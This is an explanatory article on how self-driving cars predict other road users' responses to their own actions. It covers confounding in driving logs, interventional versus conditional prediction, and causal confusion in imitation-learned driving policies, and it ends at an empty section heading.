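# Causal world models for self-driving cars: predicting how a car's own actions change what other road users do

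## How self-driving cars predict other road users, and what makes a prediction causal

A self-driving car chooses its path partly by forecasting what the people around it will do. This is hard because other people respond when the car slows, turns or changes lane. A causal world model is a learned model of traffic that captures these responses, so that an engineer or the car's software can compute how a nearby driver would react to each action the car might take. Most such models learn from recordings of real traffic. These recordings show which movements occur together, but it takes further work to find out whether one caused the other.

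Suppose a self-driving car is in a lane that ends in a couple of hundred metres, and it plans to merge ahead of a driver in the next lane. The gap in front of her is slightly short. If the car pulls in, she may slow down to make room. Or she may hold her speed, because she hasn't noticed the indicator or thinks the gap is hers, and then the car has to back out or risk a collision. Researchers call the self-driving car whose decisions they are studying the ego vehicle, or the ego.

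### From sensors to a driving policy

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) splits driving into perception, situation interpretation, planning and control. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The sensors are typically cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Situation interpretation, which most of the field calls prediction, produces the paths that each road user might take next. Planning picks a path for the self-driving car, and control works the steering and brakes. The robotaxi company Waymo describes its system in much the same order.

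In the merge, if the predictor finishes before the planner starts, its forecast for the driver in the next lane is the same whether the ego is about to pull in or wait. This is a marginal prediction, a forecast of another road user's movement that doesn't account for what the ego will do next. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) calls such forecasts "passive" and criticizes them for ignoring ego actions that may cause a critical reaction.

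An end-to-end system merges the stages into one neural network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo uses an intermediate design. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that perceives, predicts other road users and generates the car's own path, but keeps explicit objects and lanes as intermediate results. A separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates.

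For the merge, the practical difference is whether anyone can inspect the forecast. *CLEAR* (2026) notes that early end-to-end designs still trained the network on perception and prediction as intermediate tasks. Without such tasks, what the network has learned about drivers and merging cars may be spread through its weights, and nobody can read the probability that the driver yields.

Either way, the result is a driving policy, the rule that turns what the car observes into its next action or planned path. Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, the network trains on recordings of human drivers until its output matches what the human did. Its typical weakness is causal confusion, in which the network relies on a cue that accompanies the right action in the data but isn't the reason for it. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019)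 discusses this problem. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives rewards or penalties for what follows. It can therefore learn from manoeuvres that no human was recorded making, provided the simulator responds to them sensibly.

### Recordings, world models and simulators

Driving logs, which are recordings of real traffic, are plentiful. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a model trained on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. But each recording shows only the choice each driver made and what followed. If the ego car waited, the log does not show what the driver in the next lane would have done if the ego car had gone. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that any claim about an action nobody took must rest on assumptions as well as data.

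A world model is a learned model that predicts how the scene will develop, ideally for each action the ego might take. Some generate sensor data. Waymo (2026), for example, uses one to produce camera and lidar images for simulation. Others predict only how road users move on a map. Even when a world model takes the ego's action as an input, the action may not affect the prediction. *Does the Action Matter?* (2026) describes this failure, in which the model continues the motion it has observed so far and treats the action input as optional.

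Engineers can test a policy by comparing its output with what the recorded driver did. This is an open-loop test, in which the policy's actions don't affect what it observes next. In a closed-loop test they do, and *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps. The policy computes the ego car's next position from the map and the history so far, the simulator computes everyone else's next position from the same history, and the cycle repeats at the next time step.

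Simulators differ in how they move other road users. In log replay, these road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego does. This is exactly right if the ego also repeats the recorded drive, but becomes less accurate the further the ego departs from it. In reactive traffic, simulated road users respond to what the ego does. For instance, *PerlAD* (2026) generates their paths with a world model that takes the ego's plan as an input. *DriveMLP* (2026) deliberately uses log replay to train a policy because the training reward compares the ego with the recorded expert, and that comparison stops making sense once other drivers respond to the ego's deviations.

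Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replay "open-loop simulation". By the definitions above, replay is a closed-loop test with traffic that doesn't react, because the car changes its own position as it drives and so changes what it sees next.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The standard way to describe what a forecast is missing comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels (seeing, doing and imagining) by the kind of information needed to answer them.

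The seeing level includes P(yield | merge), the probability that the driver behind yields given that the ego merges. We can estimate it from recorded merges in similar scenes by counting how often the driver behind gave way. A conditional prediction belongs on this level because it forecasts another road user's movement given the observation that the ego follows a certain path.

Doing covers P(yield | do(merge)), the probability that another road user yields when the ego car's merge is set from outside, regardless of the reasons for or against merging in that scene. This is called an interventional prediction. A planner needs this kind of prediction because it compares actions such as "pull in" and "wait" to choose which one the ego car will take. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue for this reason in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that a prediction model should treat the ego car's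 planned path as an intervention.

The two probabilities can differ widely because recorded drivers did not merge at random. They tended to merge when the driver behind looked likely to let them in, so drivers yielded more often in the recorded merges than they would if cars merged at random. Pearl holds that nobody can infer interventional quantities from passive observation alone, "regardless of how big the data". A hundred times more logged driving would give a very precise estimate of P(yield | merge) but would not narrow the gap between the two probabilities. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still places supervised learning, the usual way to train a motion forecaster, on the level of seeing. Reinforcement learning does involve doing, but if the other drivers are simulated, the policy learns how simulated drivers respond to a merge.

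Imagining means answering a counterfactual question, which is about what would have happened in one particular past situation had someone acted differently. Suppose the ego merged yesterday and the driver behind braked hard. Would she have braked if the ego had stayed in its lane? In Pearl's notation this is P(brake_stay | merge, brake), the probability that she would have braked had the ego stayed, given that in fact it merged and she braked. Her hard braking is evidence that was not available beforehand, and it affects the answer because there may have been a queue ahead that she would have braked for anyway. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a set of test questions built on Pearl's levels, includes a similarly tricky question about whether the ego would still be driving the same way if the light turned green. The answer is yes if a car in front is also holding it back.

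According to Wörmann and colleagues, the two upper levels have different uses in driving. Interventional analysis helps judge an action before the car takes it, and counterfactual analysis helps explain an event, such as a crash, afterward.

### Confounders and the adjustment formula

The usual reason P(yield | merge) differs from P(yield | do(merge)) is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither causes the other. Suppose the driver in the next lane is already slowing because she is about to turn. Her slowing opens a gap, which prompts the ego car to merge, and it also makes her likely to end up behind the ego car. Merging and yielding would then correlate in the logs even if no driver had ever reacted to a merging car.

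A structural causal model writes this down as a set of equations, one per variable, each stating how the variable arises from its direct causes. Let C stand for whether she is already easing off, M for the ego's action and Y for her response. The U terms stand for everything the model leaves out:

C = f_C(U_C)

M = f_M(C, U_M)

Y = f_Y(M, C, U_Y)

We compute the effect of do(merge) by replacing the second equation with M = merge and leaving the others unchanged. Her response still depends on C and on the merge, but the merge no longer depends on C. For the counterfactual about yesterday, we first use what actually happened to narrow down the values of the U terms, then replace the second equation with M = stay and recompute Y.

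Nobody has the true equations for human drivers, but under some conditions an analyst can do without them. Write x for the ego's action, y for the response and c for a value of the confounder. Ordinary probability theory gives

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c | x)

while the adjustment formula for the interventional quantity is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c).

The two formulas differ only in the last factor. Conditional prediction weights each kind of situation by how common it is among recorded merges, while the adjustment formula weights it by how common it is overall. To apply the adjustment formula, an analyst would sort the recordings by whether the driver behind was already easing off, measure how often drivers yielded to a merge within each group, and average the results, weighting each group by its share of all the recordings. If a planner can detect which group the current scene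 belongs to, it can use P(y | x, c) directly instead of the average.

The formula holds when C includes every common cause of the ego's action and the other driver's response, and nothing that the action causes. C should not include her brake lights one second after the ego crosses the line, for example, because they are part of her response. The recordings must also contain merges in every kind of situation. If nobody merged in front of a driver who was speeding up, there is no data to estimate P(y | x, c) for that case.

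The data cannot confirm the main condition, that there is no other common cause. Pearl points out that the three-variable diagram has no testable implications, so the answer depends entirely on this assumption. This is a strong assumption for driving. For example, a dataset that stores only positions and speeds omits the hand wave with which one driver committed to waiting and signaled another to go. Logs from driverless cars look better in this respect, since a company can store everything that went into its software's decision. But if the software always makes the same choice in the same situation, the logs contain no examples of the other choice, and the formula fails for lack of data.

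Having cars merge at random and counting the results would avoid these problems, but *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023) rules out such experiments because driving is safety-critical. The same obstacle affects causal discovery, the task of inferring from data which variables or road users influence which others. Researchers therefore mostly have to work from recordings or simulation.

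### Three meanings of "causal", and two directions of influence

Driving researchers use the word "causal" in three ways that are easy to confuse. So far, we have used it to mean cause and effect. In this sense, the self-driving car's merge causes the other driver to yield if she would have responded differently had the car acted differently.

In neural network design, attention is the operation through which a network draws on other parts of a sequence when it computes one part. Causal attention uses a mask to limit each step to information from earlier steps. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* calls its video generator causal in this sense because each new frame depends only on past frames and the current inputs. A network can have this property without having learned how one road user's actions cause another to brake.

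The mask does stop the model from using later events to predict earlier ones. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) give the example of a lead car and a trailing car that both slow down. A model without a time order can learn that the cars slow together but miss which one is likely causing the other to slow. Their Waymo forecaster, *MotionLM*, generates the movements of several road users in half-second steps. An engineer can fix one car's path and generate the others' responses, each of which depends only on earlier steps. In the merge scene, this means the model can't base its forecast of what she does now on a lane change that hasn't begun. It can still attribute to the merge a slowdown that she would have made anyway. Seff and colleagues do not claim that MotionLM can model causal relationships directly, and cite unobserved confounders as a reason.

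A "causal agent" is causal in a different sense: it is a road user whose presence influences the driver of the ego vehicle. For *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people label such road users in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of logged driving. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene qualified. This influence runs from the other road user to the ego vehicle, whereas the merge decision depends on the ego vehicle's influence on another road user.

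In a real merge, the other driver's speed affects whether the ego car goes, and that decision affects her speed a moment later, all within a few seconds. These are separate effects, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. If a labeller marks her as a causal agent, the label means that the ego car takes her into account, but it doesn't show whether she would brake for the ego car. A parked lorry that the ego car has to steer around is also a causal agent, even though it won't move in response.

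## Why predictions learned from recorded driving overstate a car's influence

One way to predict how the driver behind will respond to a merge is to give the prediction network the merge as an input, along with the rest of the scene. Waymo researchers built a network that works like this in 2021, and on recorded traffic its conditional predictions were more accurate than marginal ones. They are still risky for a planner to rely on, because they describe what other drivers did when somebody merged, and the planner needs to predict what drivers will do if the ego car merges.

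### Feeding the car's path into the forecast

*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* describes a network that takes the future path of one car, the query car, and predicts the response of another, the target car. In the merge, the ego is the query car and the car behind is the target car. The network also receives the lanes, the traffic lights and everyone's recent movements. It outputs a set of possible paths for the target car, each with a probability and a margin of uncertainty around every point.

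Recordings show only the path the query car took, so the researchers trained the network on that path. They picked a random vehicle from each recorded scene, gave the network that vehicle's actual future path, and trained the network to put high probability on what the others did. In 5% of the examples they left out the query path, so the network also learned to make marginal predictions. Because the same network makes both kinds of forecast, any difference between them comes from the query path.

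The training data contained 1.9 billion vehicle examples from 19 million scenes, or about 18 years of continuous driving. The researchers tested the network on more than 8 million pairs of vehicles. For each pair, they measured how far the six most likely predicted paths were from the true path, weighting the more probable paths more heavily. Adding the query path cut this weighted error from 3.486 to 3.142, or about 10%.

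They also used the network to score how strongly two cars interact. The score compares the forecast for the target car with and without the query path, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(s_A) = Σ p(s_B | s_A) log [ p(s_B | s_A) / p(s_B) ]

Here s_A is the query car's path, and the sum runs over the target car's possible paths s_B. Suppose the driver behind has a 30% chance of slowing in the marginal forecast and a 90% chance in the forecast that takes the merge as input. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. If her chance of slowing were 30% in both forecasts, the divergence would be zero.

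Averaging the divergence over all the paths the query car might take gives the mutual information between the two cars' futures, which the researchers use as their interactivity score. When they predicted the ego's movement from only a few vehicles in a scene, choosing those vehicles by score gave better predictions than choosing the nearest ones, as long as they kept no more than four.

But mutual information is symmetric, meaning the score for A and B is always the same as the score for B and A, so a high score can't show who influenced whom. If a car brakes, a driver following close behind will almost certainly brake too, so we can infer a lot about her path from the front car's. We can infer just as much about the front car's path from hers, because she would hardly brake hard for no reason.

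A correlation between two cars' movements may not reflect influence. The paper gives an example in which two cars slow down side by side because a traffic light changes. If the light changes after the forecast is made, the query path still reveals the change, because a car that is going to stop at the line suggests a red light, and a red light means that the car in the next lane will stop too. The paper acknowledges that its model cannot distinguish correlation from causation here. If the ego stopped at a green light to let a passenger out, the driver in the next lane would keep going.

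The researchers suggest checking how probable a query path is before trusting the forecast based on it. This check would catch unusual paths but not the traffic-light problem, because slowing down at a junction is common.

### Reacting to a plan that nobody has seen

Tang and colleagues show that a conditional prediction can badly mislead a planner even without a traffic light or other outside cause. A human driver and a robot car are each 15 m from the point where their paths cross. The human is travelling at 8 m/s and the robot at 5 m/s. Whichever car would reach the crossing point sooner at its current speed has priority, and the other prepares to stop. The human has priority because she is about 1.9 seconds away and the robot is 3 seconds away. However, the robot plans to force its way through by accelerating at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s.

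Both cars normally follow the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers adjust their speed to the space ahead, with some random variation added. This lets Tang and colleagues compute two forecasts for the human driver. The conditional prediction describes what she does in cases where the robot car happens to follow the aggressive path. The interventional prediction describes what she does when they force the robot car to follow that path. Each forecast uses 10,000 trials.

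In the conditional prediction, the human driver always yields and the cars never collide. In the simulated intervention, she sometimes doesn't yield, which creates a real risk of collision. Even when she does yield, she starts braking much later than in the conditional prediction.

The plan is dangerous because, if the human holds her speed, the robot car gains priority only after about 0.75 seconds, when she is 9 m from the crossing point. To stop in that distance, she would have to brake at about 3.6 m/s², more than twice the comfortable rate in the driver model.

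The conditional prediction misses this because of how the robot car normally drives. If the human kept coming, it would usually give up and slow down. It keeps accelerating all the way mainly in the cases where she slowed early, so looking only at those cases selects the early yielders. Two time steps are enough to write this down. Let h₁ and h₂ be the human's movements and r₁ and r₂ the robot's, all given the same starting positions:

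P(h₁, h₂ | r₁, r₂) ∝ P(h₁) P(h₂ | h₁, r₁) P(r₂ | h₁, r₁)

P(h₁, h₂ | do(r₁, r₂)) = P(h₁) P(h₂ | h₁, r₁)

The conditional prediction has one extra factor, P(r₂ | h₁, r₁), which is the probability that a driver in the robot's place would have carried on with r₂ after seeing what the human did first. This factor is high if the human slowed early and low otherwise, so it raises the predicted probability of early yielding. A robot car that is committed to its plan will carry on either way, so the factor drops out. As Tang and colleagues explain it, the conditional model describes a driver who knows the robot's plan in advance.

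### Why accuracy scores reward this mistake

A company can't run this comparison with real drivers, so Tang and colleagues devised a test that needs only recordings. It checks whether the forecast of another driver's next two seconds depends on what the ego does four seconds from now, which cannot happen if the forecast treats the ego's path as an intervention.

Tang and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The contributors here are three two-second segments of the ego's future path, and the result is how accurately the network predicts the other driver's movement over the first two seconds. To hide a segment, they replace it with samples from an ordinary forecast of the ego's movement. A segment's Shapley value is the improvement in accuracy from revealing it, averaged over every order of revealing the three. For a proper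 interventional prediction, the second and third segments should score close to zero.

Tang and colleagues applied the test to Trajectron++, a well-known prediction network, on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving. The three segments reduced the average distance error by 0.0148, 0.0049 and 0.0044 m, so 39% of the benefit came from the last two, which the other driver could not have seen yet. This happened because one channel in the network summarizes the ego's whole path and uses that summary to predict every time step. When they blocked this channel, the contributions fell to 0.0053, 0.0000 and 0.0000 m.

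These averages are tiny, and they vary a lot between scenes. The test shows that the network uses information it shouldn't have, but it doesn't measure how many accidents this would cause. Tang and colleagues expect harm only in highly interactive situations, which are a small share of traffic.

An engineer relying on ordinary accuracy scores would keep the channel. One common score, where lower is better, measures how much probability the network gives to the path the other driver took. It was 1.86 without the ego's path, 1.77 with the ego's path but the channel blocked, and 1.61 with the channel open. The distance error of the best of six predicted paths was 1.61 m in both versions, so it would not have revealed the problem either.

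Tests on recorded driving have the same bias. The recorded car was responding to the people around it, so its later movements contain hints about what they did earlier, in the test data as much as in the training data. A network that uses these hints will score better than one that ignores them. The score measures how well a network predicts P(y | x) for paths that drivers chose, and no recording contains the right answers for P(y | do(x)).

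### Predicting one step at a time

The usual remedy is to predict movements in time order, as MotionLM does, so that no road user's next movement can depend on later events. Seff and colleagues justify the model's half-second steps by arguing that unimpaired drivers generally need at least that long to release the accelerator when a car ahead brakes.

For comparison, they built a version that exposes the query car's whole future from the start. They scored both versions by mean average precision, which is higher when a network ranks accurate paths above inaccurate ones. Compared with marginal predictions, the score rose by 3.7% with step-by-step conditioning and by 8.2% with the future exposed. Seff and colleagues attribute the larger gain mostly to predictions that would make no sense as reactions. Suppose the ego is waiting behind a stopped car and its planner is considering driving forward.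 In recordings, a waiting car moves forward when the one ahead of it has left. With the future exposed, the network can therefore predict that the car ahead will leave if the ego starts moving. The planner could then conclude that driving forward is safe, and the ego would hit the car ahead if it stayed stopped.

Several newer models also work step by step. *Trajeglish* (Philion, Peng and Fidler, 2023) lets an outside driving system choose the ego's movement at each step and generates everyone else's movements around it. *SMART* (2024) also generates traffic as a sequence of short movements. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) adapts *SMART* to answer what-if questions without retraining it. After each step, it replaces the movement the network generated for the ego with the one from the planned path. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues call this exact conditioning, but in terms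 of the two formulas above it is an intervention on the network, because it removes the factor for the ego's own choice.

*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example at an all-way stop. One car wants to turn right and an oncoming car wants to turn left into the same exit. In the first simulation, the right-turning car goes and the oncoming driver slows to give way. In the second, the right-turning car brakes for five seconds and the oncoming driver goes first, which also lets a third car set off earlier. The two simulations are nearly the same for the first two seconds, as they should be. In the recording, the right-turning car did go, and the first simulation matches the recording fairly well. The recording can't confirm the second simulation, because the car didn't wait.

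Working in steps isn't enough if the network still has access to other cars' plans. *CaFe* (Tung, Phoolari and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in traffic simulators that accept written instructions, such as telling one car to cut in late. These simulators may plan several seconds ahead for every car but carry out only the first part of each plan before planning again. If the network for the car behind has access to the unexecuted plan of the car cutting in, the car behind can brake before the cut-in begins.

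Tung and colleagues detect this by running each scene twice with the same random numbers in the simulator. In the second run, they delete the instructions but make the instructed cars repeat exactly the same movements. The other drivers see identical traffic in both runs, so any change in their behaviour must come from the instructions. After eight seconds, sharing the written instructions among all cars had displaced 83% of nearby moving cars by more than half a metre. The figure was 27% when each car had its own instruction but the plans were still visible, and zero in Tung and colleagues' own simulator.

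Their simulator and the one with visible plans scored almost the same on a standard realism benchmark (0.7631 and 0.7628), so this benchmark, like accuracy benchmarks, misses the error.

Engineers also can't solve the problem by removing all anticipation, because real drivers look ahead. When a car drifts toward the lane line, they prepare for it to move over. Tung and colleagues tested a version in which simulated drivers see only past movements and don't forecast what the others will do. It leaked nothing, but 9.8% of the time the driver behind hit the car that was cutting in. When each driver could forecast the others from their visible movements, the rate fell to 5.8%.

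### Reasons for merging that the recording leaves out

Predicting in time order doesn't help with a hidden confounder, one that was there before the merge and is missing from the data.

Take an invented example with round numbers. Half of all drivers are courteous. A courteous driver yields to a merging car with probability 0.95, and any other driver with probability 0.4. People who want to merge are good at telling them apart, perhaps from eye contact or a wave. They merge in front of a courteous driver 80% of the time and in front of another driver 10% of the time. The recordings contain the merges and the yielding, but nothing about courtesy. In 1,000 encounters, the counts would be:

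| Driver behind | Encounters | Recorded merges | Recorded yields | Yields if the car merged every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | 500 | 400 | 380 | 475 |
| Other | 500 | 50 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 400 | 675 |

In the logs, P(yield | merge) = 400/450 = 0.889. But if the ego merges without knowing what kind of driver is behind it, P(yield | do(merge)) = 675/1,000 = 0.675. The first number is higher because eight in every nine recorded merges were in front of a courteous driver.

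This difference can reverse a decision. Suppose a smooth merge is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and a conflict is worth −5. With the probability from the logs, the expected value of merging is 0.889 − 5 × 0.111 = +0.33, so the planner merges. With the interventional probability, it is 0.675 − 5 × 0.325 = −0.95, so the planner should wait.

A step-by-step network makes the same mistake from the first movement of the merge. Before the ego moves, there is a 50% chance that the driver behind is courteous. Once that first movement enters the sequence, the network continues it the way recorded merges continued, and 89% of those involved courteous drivers. The forecast shifts as if the merge were evidence about the driver, although an engineer or a planner simply entered the merge. In the two-step formula, the error is now in P(h₂ | h₁, r₁), the factor that both versions share, so overwriting the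 ego's movements cannot remove it.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses this error in sequence models, networks that generate one item after another. It calls the result a delusion: the system mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task. The problem arises only when there is a hidden common cause. The remedy is to treat actions as interventions, which requires a causal model. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies software agents rather than cars. It shows that a world model fitted only to observations has an irreducible error about interventions as long as such a cause is unaccounted for.

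How much this matters in practice depends on how much of what the human drivers could see is missing from the recording. Some common causes are easy to measure. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) gives the example of traffic density, which affects both how close a driver is to a collision and whether she changes lane. An analyst can count the cars and adjust for density. Courtesy is harder to measure, but it can show in how a driver moves. If the driver behind has been opening a gap for two seconds, the network can detect that from her recent movements.

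Suppose that in the same example she is courteous with probability p, given her recent movements, and that human drivers still merge in front of courteous drivers 80% of the time and in front of the other type 10% of the time. When p is 0.9, the conditional and interventional predictions are 0.94 and 0.90, and merging is worthwhile according to both. When p is 0.2, both predictions make merging a bad choice. They lead to different decisions when p is between roughly 0.32 and 0.79, where the recording leaves real doubt about whether she is courteous and a planner most needs a good forecast.

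Simulations provide some evidence of such excessive optimism. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) simulated merges from an on-ramp in front of drivers who varied in how cooperative they were. Three simpler planners that used step-by-step predictions based on the ego's path each collided in three to five of 20 runs, because they overestimated how much the drivers would cooperate. A fourth planner used the same prediction network but handled uncertainty better, and it had no collisions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a hidden confounder caused the collisions, and the number of runs was small.

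A hidden confounder can also make the ego car's influence look too small. If people force their way in mainly when their lane is about to end and traffic is packed, recorded merges will include an unusually large share of other drivers who had little room to yield. For optional merges, overstatement seems more likely, since people generally pick a gap where they expect to succeed.

### Manoeuvres that drivers rarely attempt

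Even if every dataset recorded courtesy perfectly, it would contain few of the merges where a forecast matters most. In the example, the estimate for drivers who aren't courteous comes from 50 merges. If people attempted such merges 1% of the time instead of 10%, it would come from five, and the estimate of 0.4 would have a standard error of about 0.22. More recordings would reduce this error as long as somebody attempts the manoeuvre at all, but they wouldn't solve the problem of the hidden confounder.

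Real driving data is lopsided in this way. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that most of it consists of keeping to a lane, and Tung and colleagues that aggressive cut-ins and failures to yield are rare. The 1.9 billion examples behind Waymo's network don't correct this imbalance, because each shows a path that a driver chose, while a planner may need predictions for any path the car can physically follow.

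When a planner evaluates a path unlike those in the training data, the network still returns a forecast, which may appear as certain as any other. The forecast could err in either direction, but a planner that compares many paths and picks the best will tend to choose those with forecasts that are too favourable. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend adding a detector for such unfamiliar paths. It can flag a forecast as a guess, though it can't supply a better one.

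The lack of data matters less over very short periods. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) observes that drivers take around a second to perceive and react, so for about the first second after the ego changes its action, other people's recorded movements are a reasonable guide to what they would have done. The lack of data still matters for a merge, which takes several seconds, and for Waymo's network, which predicts 15 seconds ahead.

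A simulator can show what would have happened if the car had acted differently, which recorded driving cannot. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) presents a dataset of 606 decision points built in the driving simulator CARLA. For each point, it records what happened when an expert policy drove normally and when the car instead took each of twelve other actions: accelerating, braking, steering left and steering right, each at three strengths. Each action lasted 2.5 seconds before the expert policy took over again. A network that received both the scene's history and the action predicted the car's own path with an average error of 2.20 m, compared with 4.24 m from the history alone and 4.90 m from the action alone.

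The dataset is limited as causal evidence. Khanzada and colleagues restarted each drive from the beginning instead of restoring the simulator's exact state, so the scenes before the thirteen actions match closely but not perfectly, and they do not claim to have measured exact causal effects. Their benchmark scores the ego's path and measures such as its distance from other road users, but does not directly score how another driver responds. The other drivers are also simulated by CARLA, and if they yield more readily than people do, a network trained on all thirteen actions will learn that exaggerated yielding.

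## Learned models that respond to the wrong cues

A network can also incorrectly model how the surroundings influence the ego car. Recordings of human drivers show when each driver braked, steered or waited, but not why. A policy that relies on something that only accompanied the braking can still crash the car, even if it matches the recordings almost perfectly.

### The brake light on the dashboard

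The standard example of causal confusion comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Suppose two identical networks learn to drive from video taken inside a car. One network's video includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the other's has the dashboard masked. Both learn to match the driver's braking, but only the one trained without the dashboard drives well on the road.

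The light is a perfect cue for braking in the recordings, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on and can ignore the pedestrian in front of the car. When this network drives, it never starts braking, because it brakes only if the light is on, and the light comes on only if the network brakes.

The confounder is whether the driver was already braking a moment ago. If she was, the light is on now and she is probably still braking. The same correlation holds in recordings set aside for testing, so an open-loop test won't expose the problem. The correlation breaks down only when the policy chooses the actions itself.

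Extra information can therefore make a policy worse. To show this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the network with this extra input predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but played worse. They also cite an experiment by other researchers, who trained driving policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Adding the car's past positions to the input improved the prediction score on held-out data from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is better), but average collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49. The collision counts varied widely, but the number of times someone had to intervene also more than doubled.

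### Trying out candidate causes

To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues first train one network that contains a policy for each candidate causal graph. If n numbers describe a scene, each may or may not cause the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs, each written as a list G of ones (causes) and zeros (non-causes). The network receives G and a copy of the scene in which every supposed non-cause is set to zero. They repeatedly draw a new random G during training, so the network learns how to act under any of the graphs.

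The recordings can't settle which graph is right, so the second stage is an intervention. The researchers let the policy for one graph act for a whole episode and note its total reward. They then fit a linear regression that gives each input a weight w, which is high if episodes that used the input went well. They pick the next graph with probability

p(G) ∝ exp(w · G)

so graphs with useful inputs come up more often. After enough episodes, they keep the most probable graph. In the brake-light example, a policy that used the light and ignored the pedestrian would soon crash, and its low reward would count against that graph. In a second version, the researchers ask the expert what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagree most.

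On two simple control tasks, the first version identified the true causes within tens of episodes and performed nearly as well as a policy that never had the misleading input. For three Atari games, the researchers first compressed each image to 30 or 50 numbers. Letting the policies play then recovered the lost performance in two games and part of it in the third, but asking the expert didn't help.

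The method was not tested on driving, where it would be harder to use. It needs inputs that separate causes from distractions, which raw camera images don't do. It also requires running bad policies, which would be dangerous on a real road.

A more practical remedy is to record where the driver was looking. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, tracked people's eyes while they drove in CARLA. They turned the gaze points from neighbouring frames into a map g, with values near 1 where the driver looked and near 0 elsewhere. Then they trained a policy to minimize

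L = L_imitation + λ · mean[(a − g)²]

Here L_imitation is the error in copying the driver's actions, a is a map of where the network's image layers are most active, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. People watch the pedestrian rather than the dashboard light, so the second term penalizes a network whose activity is concentrated on the light. The car doesn't need an eye tracker after training.

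With 200 recorded drives (71 minutes), the gaze term raised the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% under new combinations of weather and lighting. The paper's headline figure of 76% comes from comparing this gain with that of the next-best method. The researchers trained only one model per method in CARLA, so luck may explain part of the difference.

### Policies that copy their own last action

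The gaze method is not designed for the copycat problem, a form of causal confusion in which a policy repeats what its car was just doing. Gaze shows which part of an image matters, but a policy can attend to the right car in the image and still use it to infer the speed of the car it is driving.

Suppose a recording at ten frames per second shows a driver waiting 30 seconds at a red light and then setting off. The rule "do the same as in the last frame" is right in 299 of the 300 frames. A policy that has learned this rule may never leave the light. *DriveAdapter* (Jia, 2023) describes policies that stay at an intersection forever in this way, which researchers also call the inertia problem. When the car is moving, the same rule makes it brake too late if the car ahead slows down.

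The problem still needed a remedy in late 2026. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an open recipe for training a camera-based policy, lists it as one of two main difficulties. The policy receives its own speed, which it may learn to copy. It can also receive target points 40, 60 and 80 m ahead on its route, and may then learn another shortcut, steering toward the next point even when it lies off the road.

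In the first stage of training, the network learns to find the road and other objects in the images, without the speed or the target points. In the second, a planner learns to drive with the speed but still without the target points. The third stage adds the target points but drops each one with a probability of 91%, so all three are missing from about 75% of the examples and the planner still has to use the images.

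The policy also receives a camera image from one second earlier, although past positions made the *Grand Theft Auto* policy worse. A single image shows no motion, so without the earlier image the planner could judge how the scene is changing only from its own speed.

KE:SAI trained the policy in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public driving data and reports that it matches the best comparable published policies on six benchmarks. These scores measure the whole method, so they don't show how often the policy still copies its own speed.

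Reinforcement learning addresses the problem more directly, because a policy that never leaves the traffic light earns little reward. *RAD* (2025) combines it with imitation and reports a collision rate one third that of policies trained by imitation. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) trains without human paths. A teacher policy with privileged information learns by trial and error in simulated traffic built from driving logs, and a camera-based student then imitates the teacher. The student no longer learns human habits, but it can still link the teacher's actions to the wrong cues.

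### Teachers who react to what the student cannot see

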